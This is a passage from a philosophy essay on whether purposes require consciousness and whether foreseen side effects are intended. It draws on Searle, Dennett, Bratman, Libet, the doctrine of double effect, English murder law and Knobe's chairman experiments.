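The same test applies to outcomes beyond the plan. Suppose a chess computer keeps exchanging queens early in its games. It may be aiming at the exchanges, or they may be a by-product of its taking whatever pieces it can. If its past games fit both explanations, its opponent has to set up a position in which exchanging queens would lose a rook, and see what it does. Bratman similarly asked what each of his two bombers would do if the children left the school. But he thought that what each would do follows from what he has committed himself to, whereas for Dennett, having an aim is nothing more than a pattern in what the agent would do across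 such situations. On Dennett's view, if no possible position would separate the two explanations, there is no fact about whether the computer was aiming at the exchanges.

### The insurance fire and the termites

We best predict what the man who burns down his garage will do by assuming that he wants the insurance money and believes the fire will both get it for him and destroy the neighbour's car. If we also assumed that he wanted to destroy the car, we would wrongly predict that he would try to keep it by the wall. He therefore foresaw the loss of the car, but it wasn't one of his goals.

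This account uses what the man knows, unlike the accounts on which goals need no mind, because his knowledge helps to predict him. He will probably have something ready to say when the neighbour knocks. If he claims never to have noticed a car parked against his own wall, an observer who follows the strategy has good reason to disbelieve him. But two observers could make all the same predictions about him and still disagree about whether he destroyed the car intentionally.

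A list of a single termite worker's responses to soil would predict its behavior at least as well as attributing to it a desire for fresh air. The colony is a more plausible candidate for having a goal. If a colony restored the flow of air by different means after different kinds of damage, an observer who didn't know how any worker behaves might still predict the repairs by supposing that the colony wanted fresh air and could tell when the air was stale. The colony would then have ventilation as a goal in the same sense that the chess computer has checkmate as one.

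If colonies only ever rebuild the same shape, the design stance predicts their repairs as well as the intentional stance does. Ventilation would then be the mound's function, and there would be no reason to say that the colony wanted anything. If the repairs did favour the intentional stance, some people would still deny that the colony was acting for a purpose. They would have to explain what else acting for a purpose requires, because Dennett's account requires nothing more.

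## The view that real purposes require consciousness

Many people who deny that a termite colony could act for a purpose would give its lack of consciousness as the reason. On their view, attributing a desire for fresh air to the colony might predict every repair to the mound and still be only a manner of speaking, because the colony never feels anything. This view is easy to refute if it means that an agent must be aware of each purpose while acting on it. The woman who works a sweet wrapper loose during a conversation acts on a purpose without noticing what her fingers are doing. A weaker, more defensible version holds that only a being capable of consciousness can have purposes, and that it must be able to become conscious of each of them.

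### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle gives the best-known defence of this version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he compares three remarks about thirst. A man who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty. His thirst has what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality, because he really does want to drink, whatever anybody says about him. He also says that his unwatered lawn is thirsty, but the lawn has only "as-if" intentionality, which for Searle isn't a kind of intentionality at all. Finally, he says that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". The sentence really does mean this, but its meaning comes from the people who use it, so its intentionality is derived. A corkscrew's purpose is derived in much the same way, because people make corkscrews to open bottles.

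Searle quotes a pharmacology journal article that calls the digestive tract highly intelligent and says it makes decisions, since it senses what food contains and adjusts its contractions. He doubts that anyone could seriously believe these decisions are like a person's. He also argues that if as-if cases counted, everything would have a mind, because a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. The gut is a better example than the stone. Dennett can exclude the stone, like the lectern, because attributing a desire to it doesn't help anyone predict anything new. He can't exclude the gut so easily, since a doctor might well predict what it will do by asking what it is trying to do.

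Searle accepts that unconscious mechanisms can be useful to an organism. Plants turn their leaves towards the light because a growth hormone, auxin, builds up unevenly in them, and plants that did this survived. He concludes that the plant tends to survive because it turns, but that it doesn't turn in order to survive. Wright would take the same facts to show that the leaves turn for the sake of the light. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), Searle wants psychologists to revise many of their own explanations in the same way. He thinks that if nobody could ever become conscious of a supposed mental rule, psychologists should replace it with a brain mechanism and an account of what the mechanism is good for.

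### Searle's argument in steps

Beliefs and desires are always about things under some aspects and not others, which Searle calls their aspectual shape. For example, a man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although they are the same thing. Purposes have aspectual shape too. The man at the pump in Anscombe's example may be trying to fill the cistern and not to beat out a rhythm, though he does both with the same movements. If his aims had no aspectual shape, there would be no fact about which of the many things he brings about is his purpose.

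Searle's argument has seven steps, roughly as follows.

1. Only intrinsic intentionality is genuinely mental.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have it. People mean it literally when they say that a man in a dreamless sleep believes Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape, which matters to the agent.
4. No facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, add up to an aspectual shape.
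5. While a belief or desire is unconscious, nothing of it exists except the state of the neurons.
6. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only by being a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. An unconscious mental state is therefore a feature of the brain that is able to cause a conscious thought with that shape.

Searle's connection principle holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. A son's hatred of his father can therefore be mental even if repression keeps it from becoming conscious. The fatty coating on the son's nerve fibres also helps him think, but it isn't mental, because it could never become a conscious thought.

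Opponents mostly reject the fourth step. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, rebuilds the argument premise by premise and finds that the claim most open to dispute is that unconscious states have no aspectual shape of their own. Neurons pass on electrical impulses, but they also stand in causal relations to things outside the head, and many philosophers hope to explain what a state is about through such relations. For example, *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) answers Searle with Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which makes no mention of consciousness and holds that a state's content depends roughly on what states of that kind were selected to do.

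Searle would reply that such relations are too coarse. Whatever links a person's neurons to rabbits also links them to attached parts of rabbits, yet people have beliefs about rabbits rather than about those parts. Kriegel argues that when somebody consciously thinks about rabbits, either a subtle natural relation or something supernatural makes the thought about rabbits. If the relation is natural, an unconscious state might have it too. Searle can't choose the supernatural option, because he insists that consciousness is as biological as digestion. He could say that consciousness is itself the natural fact that makes the difference, but he doesn't explain how it does so. Kriegel admits that naturalists haven't explained aspectual shape either, so the fourth step is neither proved nor refuted.

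A critic could instead give up the second step. Kriegel imagines a fish that detects a whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether the fish's brain registers a whale or whale parts, but the information in its brain still explains why it fled. On this view, unconscious states could explain behaviour without being about anything in particular. The fish would still have a goal in the broad sense, and it would be hard to say what a purpose would add.

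The words "in principle" also cause trouble. Searle considers people who have exactly the brain state that makes others want water, and who go looking for it, but who can never become conscious of wanting it. He answers that the state is able to cause the conscious desire but something in them must be blocking it. Critics reply that this answer would make unconscious rules of grammar mental, which Searle set out to deny. Most English speakers pronounce the "ng" in "singer" and "finger" differently without knowing the rule. If another species had the same brain state and applied the rule consciously, Searle would have to say that something blocks English speakers from being conscious of it.

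Ned Block also objected that there could be a zombie, a being that has beliefs and desires but no experience. Searle replies that nothing could make it true that such a being wanted water and not H₂O. Even if it said that it wanted only water, somebody would still have to interpret the word "water". This reply again relies on the fourth step, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that step. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats a zombie with intentional agency as conceivable, and notes that consciousness would be necessary by definition only if somebody could show that agency itself requires it.

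### Freud's inkstand

Sigmund Freud thought that people often act on purposes they don't recognise. In *Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), he claims that there is "a sense and purpose" behind the small mishaps of healthy people, and he includes one of his own. His sister admired his desk but said that the inkstand didn't match and that he should get a prettier one. Some hours later, he sat down to write and made an oddly clumsy sweep of his hand, which knocked the inkstand's marble cover to the floor and broke it but missed all the more valuable ornaments nearby. Freud concluded that he had broken it on purpose without realising it, perhaps so that his sister would give him a new inkstand.

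The philosopher David Velleman accepts this interpretation for the sake of argument. Freud wanted to be rid of the inkstand, and this desire guided his hand in a movement that would achieve it. He seems to meet Davidson's conditions, but he didn't decide to break anything, and he would have been surprised to learn why he had done it. Velleman calls such behaviour activity, and distinguishes it from action in the full sense. Seifert's essay *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2011), which shares its title with Velleman's book, quotes his complaint that Davidson's model explains only what makes behaviour "purposeful activity". Velleman also says in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* that an agent can act out of motives without acting for any reason.

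The story is weak evidence of an unrecognised purpose, because a clumsy man might have broken the same cover, and Freud had a theory that led him to look for a motive. But the story would be useful even if it were invented, because it shows that the idea of an unrecognised purpose makes sense. Searle can agree, since he accepts that a man may crawl about the floor because a hypnotist told him to, while sincerely explaining that he is looking for his watch. Searle says that this man unconsciously intends to crawl. Both the hypnotised man and Freud could have become conscious of what they were doing, so neither case is a counterexample to the connection principle.

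Skilled and habitual acts are more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Butcher Ding, a character in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, who is so in harmony with his task that he seems to work without thought or effort. A person driving home by her usual route changes gear on purpose but without thinking about it. Markus Schlosser argued in 2019 that such acts are intentional as long as a consciously accessible intention starts and guides them. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes his further claim that intentional action in general depends on conscious intention, although particular intentional acts do not. That seems right about the driver, who once had to think about the clutch and could do so again.

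Bratman's account does not require even this much consciousness. None of the roles he gives to intentions in planning requires experience, so a being that had never felt anything could in theory have intentions, though Searle would call them as-if intentions. Bratman's followers can ask what is missing, since the being would form plans, abandon them when they failed and try others. Searle's answer is again aspectual shape, and whether that answer works depends on his fourth step.

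### When awareness comes

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues tried to find out whether people become aware of deciding to move before or after their brains start preparing the movement. They asked a few students to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards each student reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. When the students had not planned a movement, this build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it, but they reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it.

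Libet took this to show that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person knows about it. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the participants had consciously agreed to move their fingers before the build-up began, so only their awareness of the exact moment came late. In Bratman's terms, the experiment measures the timing of a present-directed intention and gives little evidence about the future-directed intention that brought it about.

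Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the build-up in 2012. They proposed that activity in the brain's motor areas drifts up and down at random, and that a person who is free to move at any time does so when the activity crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement would then show a slow rise, because researchers have selected stretches that ended in a crossing. To test this, they sometimes interrupted the wait with an unpredictable click, and participants had to move as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow drift that had begun before the click. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger confirmed two further predictions of a model in which the noise at each moment resembles the noise just before it.

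Random drift may not be the whole explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had participants wait for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead whenever they chose, and in others they skipped when told to. Their brain activity became more similar across trials before the skips they chose themselves, which suggests some consistent preparation. An accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise shrank before people acted. *Probing for intentions* (2025) found that the early part of the readiness potential doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move, but describes its significance as contested.

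A 2021 meta-analysis by Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese found roughly the same order of events as Libet. Its estimate of the most important interval, between the brain activity and the reported intention, came from only six studies and was very uncertain. If Schurger is right, that interval doesn't show that the brain decided early. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) notes that a conscious decision to move now could still coincide with the crossing of the threshold, though it is unclear what the decision would contribute if the crossing is random. On either reading, the participants became aware of their aim, so the results don't count against Searle or Bratman.

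### Goals set by words

John Bargh and his colleagues tried in 2001 to give people a goal without their noticing. Participants did a word-search puzzle that contained either neutral words or words such as "win", "strive" and "achieve", and then did other puzzles. Those who had seen the achievement words found an average of about 26 words in the later puzzles, and the others about 21.5. In another experiment, a voice over an intercom told participants to stop. Fifty-seven per cent of those who had seen achievement words carried on working, compared with 22 per cent of the others. When questioned, hardly anyone suspected that the first puzzle had affected them.

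Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in 2013, with 98 and 66 participants, and found no effect in either. However, Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 352 results from 133 studies in which people encountered words incidentally, and estimated an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, with only slight signs of publication bias. A larger meta-analysis in 2023 gave a similar figure. But David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo found low statistical power and publication bias in field studies of goal priming, and a meta-analysis can't fully correct for unpublished failures or flexible analysis. Until large preregistered studies reproduce the original experiments, the average effect is weak evidence that words can give people goals.

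Even a reliable effect would not settle what the achievement words did. Everyone in Bargh's first experiment was consciously trying to find words, so the achievement words may only have strengthened an aim that people already had. Carrying on after the order to stop looks more like a separate purpose, because people expect purposes to persist. The participants were unaware of what had influenced them, but they may still have known that they wanted to find more words.

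### Acts that people disown

Some brain injuries cause more dramatic cases. Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues described a woman whose left hand, to her dismay, picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. Later it grabbed her brother's ice cream, and when she tried to stop it with her right hand, the ice cream fell on the floor. Neurologists call this anarchic hand. Patients know the hand is theirs but deny that they are doing what it does. Most have damage near the midline of the frontal lobes, often with damage to the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain.

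Reaching for fish bones and bringing them to the mouth takes a well-organised series of movements, so the case shows that a patient's behaviour can have a goal the patient rejects. It's less clear that anyone had the purpose of eating the bones. One explanation is that objects within reach always prompt such movements, which the areas damaged in this patient would normally suppress. If so, there is no hidden intention. But if the two halves of a patient's brain are disconnected, the half that controls the left hand might be conscious of an aim that the half that controls speech can't report. The patient's denial fits both explanations. Researchers would learn more by testing whether the hand finds new ways to get the food when something blocks it.

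Early one morning in May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed some people. He had been on good terms with both, and sleep disorders ran in his family. Medical experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution produced no expert to contradict them. The jury acquitted him, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict on the ground of automatism, the legal term for behaviour that isn't under voluntary control. In 1991, an English court had instead treated Barry Burgess's violence while asleep as a form of insanity.

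The court had to decide whether Parks was responsible, not whether he had experiences. Someone who remembers nothing of a drive may still have seen the road during it. If Parks was unconscious throughout, complicated behaviour that responds to traffic and turnings can happen without awareness, which supports the view that goals don't require experience. But it doesn't follow that he went to the house for a purpose. If anything, his acquittal suggests that people hesitate to attribute purposes to someone they believe is unconscious.

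Parks and everyone in the experiments had been conscious for most of their lives, and Parks had learned to drive while awake. Removing awareness from a single act, or from a few seconds before it, can't show whether a creature that was never conscious could have learned to act for a purpose.

### The burning car and the mound

The man who burns down his garage is conscious that the car will burn, but knowing about a result doesn't make it an aim, so Searle's condition doesn't settle whether he intended to destroy it. He might have a grudge against the neighbour that he has never admitted to himself. If he kept finding excuses to put off the fire on nights when the car was elsewhere, that would be a reason to suspect one. Searle could count the grudge as real if it could become a conscious wish to ruin the car. Without such signs, the loss of the car remains something he only foresaw.

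If a termite colony can't be conscious, then on Searle's view ventilation is a useful effect of the building, like the turning of leaves towards the light, and is nobody's purpose. He is less sure about single insects, since he admits he doesn't know what to say about grasshoppers and fleas. If a worker does have experiences, it might want to put down its load, but it would hardly be thinking of ventilation. On an account like Bratman's, the colony wouldn't need experiences, but it would need a state that committed it to getting fresh air and guided its search for means. Nothing described so far shows that it has one.

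A large, well-replicated experiment in which people pursued an unnoticed goal by new means whenever the old ones failed would refute the view that purposes must be conscious at the time. Searle could accept this result, provided that the participants were capable of becoming aware of the goal. He would have more reason to change his mind if naturalists explained how an unconscious state could be about water and not H₂O. His opponents might concede part of his view if neuroscientists found that animals can adapt their means to new circumstances only through the brain processes that produce consciousness. That would show that consciousness is necessary for purposes in these kinds of animals, but not that it is part of what a purpose is.

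## Whether a foreseen side effect is intended

A man burns down his garage for the insurance payment, knowing that the fire will destroy his neighbour's car. Two philosophers can agree about everything he knows, wants and would do if the neighbour drove the car away, and still disagree about whether he intends to destroy it. On the broad view he does, because he knowingly destroys it. On the narrow view, people intend only their ends and the means they take to them, so he intends the fire and the insurance payment but not the loss of the car.

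### The broad view

Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known statement of the broad view in *The Methods of Ethics*. He proposed that in exact moral and legal discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable. He argued that nobody can escape responsibility for a bad result he foresaw by pleading that he didn't desire it, either as an end or as a means. The man with the garage couldn't excuse himself by telling his neighbour that he never wanted to harm the car. Sidgwick thought that someone who foresees the consequences of an act and goes ahead has chosen all of them, including those he doesn't want. He used "motive" for the consequences the agent desires, so a man who commits perjury to save his father's life has a good motive and a bad intention.

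The view is hard to believe because it includes "probable" results. A surgeon may operate on a dying patient who she thinks will probably die on the table, but it would be odd to say that she intends the death she is trying to prevent. The view is easier to defend if it covers only results that the agent thinks are certain.

Even then, responsibility doesn't establish intention, because people can be responsible for things they didn't intend. A driver who kills a cyclist while reading a text message is responsible for the death, although he didn't foresee it. So the man's responsibility for destroying the car doesn't show that he intended to destroy it. Sidgwick might not have minded this objection much, since he was recommending a use of the word "intention" and admitted that people who speak of an intention usually have desired consequences in mind. His usage is suitable for deciding whom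 to blame, but less useful for working out what the agent was trying to do.

### The narrow view

Thomas Aquinas took the narrow view in the thirteenth century, in discussing killing in self-defence. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, he says that one act may have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". A woman who kills an attacker while defending herself may intend only to save her own life. Aquinas added that she acts wrongly if she uses more violence than she needs. This makes sense if people fit their actions to their aims. Once the attacker is on the ground, she can stop if she is trying to survive, but would have to continue if she were trying to kill him.

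The best argument for the narrow view is that the man fails at what he was trying to do if the garage doesn't burn, but has only made a wrong prediction if the garage burns and the car somehow survives. In Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective, the garage would be an item on the shopping list, while the car would appear only in the detective's record of what the man did. The broad view calls both outcomes intended, and so loses a difference that matters to anyone trying to understand him.

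Sidgwick doubted that people can always separate their aims in this way. He used Jeremy Bentham's case of a man who prosecutes someone he believes guilty, but out of malice. If duty and malice would lead him to exactly the same act, Sidgwick thought, the man can't decide to act from one and not the other. That may be true, but Sidgwick also noticed that malice might lead the prosecutor to take unfair advantage of his enemy or insult him needlessly. This is enough for the narrow view, because an onlooker can find out what the prosecutor is after by watching what he does where the two motives would lead to different acts.

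On both views, the termites don't intend to ventilate their mound, as long as no worker foresees that the mound will move air.

One side says that the man intended to destroy the car, and the other says that he destroyed it knowingly. The choice of word matters once people adopt a rule that treats intended harm differently from foreseen harm. Without such a rule, the two sides may seem to be arguing only about a word, because they describe the same facts.

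### The doctrine of double effect

Catholic moralists developed the doctrine of double effect from Aquinas's writing. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though she may not cause it as a means to the same good. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, she must meet four conditions at once. In a common example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track. A bystander can turn a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person.

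1. What she does must be good in itself, or at least neither good nor bad. Turning a switch passes, but lying under oath would not, whatever good came of it.
2. She must intend the good effect and not the bad one. A bystander who turns the switch because she hates the man on the side track fails this condition, although her hand moves in the same way.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the one man's death does nothing to save them. If she instead pushed a man in front of the trolley to stop it, she would save the five by means of what happened to him.
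4. She must have a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect. Saving five lives might be enough, but saving a rare wildflower on the main track would not be.

No defender of the doctrine of double effect thinks that "I didn't intend it" is a sufficient excuse. Many also require the agent to keep the harm as small as she can, and Michael Walzer argued that this includes accepting some extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. Some of the strictest defenders, including Anscombe according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deny that the doctrine permits the bystander to turn the trolley.

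The doctrine makes sense only if the narrow view is right about what people intend. On the broad view, the bystander who turns the switch intends the one man's death, and the second condition would rule out almost any act with a known victim. But the narrow view doesn't depend on the doctrine. T. M. Scanlon, for example, thinks that a person's intentions affect how we should judge her reasoning, but that they don't affect whether her act was permissible in the way the doctrine requires.

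### The trapped potholers

In 1967 Philippa Foot described a party of cave explorers who have let a fat man lead them out of a cave. He gets stuck in the entrance while the water rises behind him, and the others will drown unless they clear the way with a stick of dynamite. Suppose they say that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death. If he miraculously survived, they would be delighted and their plan would still have worked, so by the test of failure his death is a side effect.

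Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble explaining why. They would have to say how close a result must be to the agent's aim to count as part of it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and Galvão (2021), in *Doutrina do Duplo Efeito*, describes it as the challenge of explaining the distinction between intention and mere foresight. Jonathan Bennett raised it about a terror bomber like Bratman's. The bomber needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that the civilians are dead, so he could claim that their actual deaths are no part of his plan. FitzPatrick (2006) notes in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that many people use the distinction to separate terrorist acts from certain acts of war, which they couldn't do if that excuse were a good one.

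One solution is that an agent intends whatever her means consist in, but not everything they cause. A man blown to pieces by dynamite is dead without anything further having to happen, whereas a bomb that falls on a munitions factory kills people in nearby houses only after the blast travels to them. This deals with the potholers, but it makes intention depend too much on how the killing works. Suppose a surgeon removes a healthy man's heart to give it to someone else. The man dies a few minutes later because he has no heart, so his death is an effect of the surgeon's means, and on this proposal the surgeon doesn't intend it. Besides, if a man can want water without wanting H₂O, as Searle held, it is not obvious that people intend whatever their means consist in.

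Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves his purpose, instead of whether he intends the harm. If this involvement harms the victim, Quinn calls it direct agency and says it is harder to justify than other harmful acts. The potholers can't clear the entrance without doing something to the fat man, so this is direct agency whether or not they intend his death.

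Quinn's proposal has two problems. First, it covers acts that defenders of double effect wanted to permit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends deliberately uses his own body as a shield. Defenders had said that he merely foresees his own death, but Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved him onto the grenade, we would certainly say the shover intended the harm to him. Second, Quinn doesn't answer the original question of whether a foreseen side effect is intended, and he grants that some of the harm his rule covers is arguably not intentional.

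According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem of closeness has no clear resolution, but it is more of a problem for the doctrine of double effect than for the narrow view that people intend only their ends and means. The potholers who blow up the man blocking their way out of a cave may be right that his death is neither an end nor a means for them. Their excuse is outrageous because they expect it to affect whether lighting the fuse is permissible.

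### Murder in English law

English judges have had to tell juries whether a foreseen side effect counts as intended, because murder in England and Wales requires an intention to kill or cause really serious harm. In *Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that foreseeing death or serious harm as likely was enough, and that the law would treat the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and juries now have to decide what was actually in the defendant's mind.

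The judges then disagreed about how likely the defendant must have thought the result. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman had killed her romantic rival's children by burning down the rival's house. Three of the five Law Lords upheld her murder conviction, but they differed on whether she had to foresee death or serious harm as highly probable, as probable, or as a serious risk. In *Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords narrowed the test to a probability "little short of overwhelming", but also suggested that juries ask whether the result was a "natural consequence" of the act. In the following year's case of Hancock and Shankland, two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed a taxi driver taking another miner to work. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the miner. The jury heard the *Moloney* guidance and convicted them of murder, but the appeal courts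 found the guidance misleading because it left out probability.

The present test comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Nedrick* (1986), which the House of Lords approved with small changes in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could find that he intended to injure the child if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. It held that, where a simple direction on intention isn't enough, a jury may not find intention unless it is sure that death or serious harm was a virtual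 certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

A defendant intends a result he is trying to bring about, even if it is unlikely. A gunman who fires at a man almost out of range intends to kill him, even if he expects to miss. But if a terrorist's bomb kills a member of the disposal team, the terrorist may be guilty only of manslaughter, since he probably didn't think the death was virtually certain. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment in *Woollin*, accepted this consequence and pointed out that a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

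It is less clear whether knowing that a result is virtually certain counts as intending it or is only evidence of intending it. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which sounds like a definition. But the direction to the jury states only when jurors may *not* find intention. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated the test as a rule of evidence but saw "very little to choose" between that and a rule of substantive law, according to a case note from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors.

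Whether virtual certainty defines intention or is only evidence of it matters philosophically. If it defines intention, the law has adopted a version of the broad view. If it is only evidence, the law could still hold the narrow view, with the jury inferring the defendant's aim from what he knew. But such knowledge can be poor evidence of an aim. The man with the garage was certain that the car would burn, but he would have been relieved to find it gone, so burning it was not his aim.

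Defining intention by virtual certainty would also conflict with what the law allows doctors to do. At the trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams in 1957, the judge, Patrick Devlin, said that a doctor may give drugs to relieve pain even if they shorten the patient's life. But if virtual certainty defined intention, a doctor who knew that the necessary dose would kill would intend to kill. Palliative care specialists agree that opioids, properly used, rarely shorten life, so the problem arises less often than people suppose. Lord Steyn also gave judges some flexibility by saying that "intent" need not mean exactly the same thing throughout the criminal law.

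A killing can also be murder when the death went beyond the plan. Someone who stabs another person in the hand, meaning to injure him seriously, is guilty of murder if the victim dies of the wound. *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, provisionally proposes to call this second-degree murder and to keep first-degree murder for killers who intended death. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and Rozenberg, in *Murder, she wrote*, reports that final recommendations are due in 2028. If foreseeing a result as virtually certain still counted as intending it, juries under this proposal would sometimes have to decide whether a defendant was virtually certain that the victim would die or only that the victim would be badly hurt.

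### Purposely and knowingly

The American Law Institute largely avoided the word "intention" in its Model Penal Code, published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws. Under the Code, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. A man who sets out to burn down his garage, aware that the car inside is practically certain to burn too, burns the garage purposely and the car knowingly.

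The Code often treats purpose and knowledge alike. Killing someone purposely and killing someone knowingly are both murder, so a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance on its cargo can't defend himself by saying he didn't aim to kill the passengers. But the Code treats them differently for accomplices, who must act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. A shopkeeper who sells a ladder, knows that the customer will use it for a burglary and cares only about being paid would not be an accomplice under that wording.

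This seems a better arrangement than the English one. Sidgwick was right that people must answer for what they knowingly do, and the drafters could hold the passengers' killer responsible without claiming that he aimed to kill them. They could still make a person's aim a requirement where they thought it mattered.

### The chairman and the environment

Philosophers often defend these views by appealing to what people would ordinarily say. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked each of 78 people in a Manhattan park about one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says that he just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and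 it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

Most people who read the first story (82 per cent) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Most who read the second (77 per cent) said that he did *not* help it intentionally. Knobe found a similar pattern when he gave another 42 people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When the lieutenant's order moved them into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 70 per cent said he had not done so intentionally.

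Knobe also asked how much blame or praise each man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to say that the side effect was intentional. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because he calculated it across the good and bad stories together. Some correlation would appear even if, among people who read the same story, those who gave higher ratings were no more likely to call the side effect intentional.

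The basic difference has held up well. *The Knobe Effect*, an early review, lists replications with many other stories, people from another culture, and children. In 2018, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with several thousand people in many countries and again found a very large difference. The difference may not be universal, though. In 2017, Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat tested adults from eight cultures and found that people in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu were more likely to call the *good* side effect intentional.

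### Three explanations

Knobe's own explanation is that moral considerations help determine how people apply the concept of acting intentionally. On the strongest version of this view, people who call the harm intentional make no mistake, because a side effect's badness is part of what makes it intentional. The result holds across many stories, which supports this view. But in a case Knobe tested later, a businessman in Nazi Germany starts a programme for profit, knowing that it will break a racial law and not caring. People tended to say that he broke the law intentionally, although they presumably thought breaking it was good. So the concept may be sensitive to rule-breaking, even when people reject the rule.

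Others think that intention isn't a moral concept, but that moral judgement distorts how people apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests comparing a bystander who turns a trolley onto one person to save five with another who does it to save a wildflower. Someone who says that only the second intends the death has probably let disapproval affect her description. If people call harms intended because they have already judged them wrong, double effect is unreliable as a moral guide. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suspected that the distortion is in what people say, not what they think, and that people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. Knobe notes in his reply that they didn't dispute that people talk this way.

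A third kind of explanation is that people are responding to something about the agent that happens to differ between the stories. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argued that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally. He described a man who orders a drink and learns that the price has gone up by a dollar, and another who learns that his drink comes in a free souvenir cup. Neither man cares about the change. Far more people said that the first man paid the extra dollar intentionally than that the second got the cup intentionally, although neither did anything wrong. The comparison is imperfect because paying the dollar is a means of getting the drink, not a side effect.

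Chandra Sripada proposed that people decide whether a side effect is intended by asking whether it fits the agent's deeper values. The chairman says he doesn't care about harming the environment, which suggests he has little regard for it, so harming it seems more in character for him than helping it. In a survey with Sara Konrath, Sripada found that people's views of the chairman's values predicted their answers about intention better than their moral judgements of him did. But people may think worse of his values because they blame him, and a survey can't easily show which comes first.

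The stories differ in how bad the side effect is, whether it breaks a rule, whether it is a downside of the plan, and what the story suggests about the chairman's character, so the original experiment can't show which explanation is right. A better experiment would vary these factors separately. For example, the chairman could be a committed environmentalist who regretfully accepts the harm to save the company. If people still said that he harmed the environment intentionally, his values would not be the explanation. If their judgments of harming and helping no longer differed much, Sripada would probably be right.

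### "Intentionally" and "intention"

Most people's answers in the experiment fit neither the narrow view nor the broad view, which is a problem for both if they are meant to describe how people use the word "intentionally". The narrow view implies that neither chairman affected the environment intentionally, since neither had that effect as an end or a means, while Sidgwick's broad view implies that both did, because both knew what would happen.

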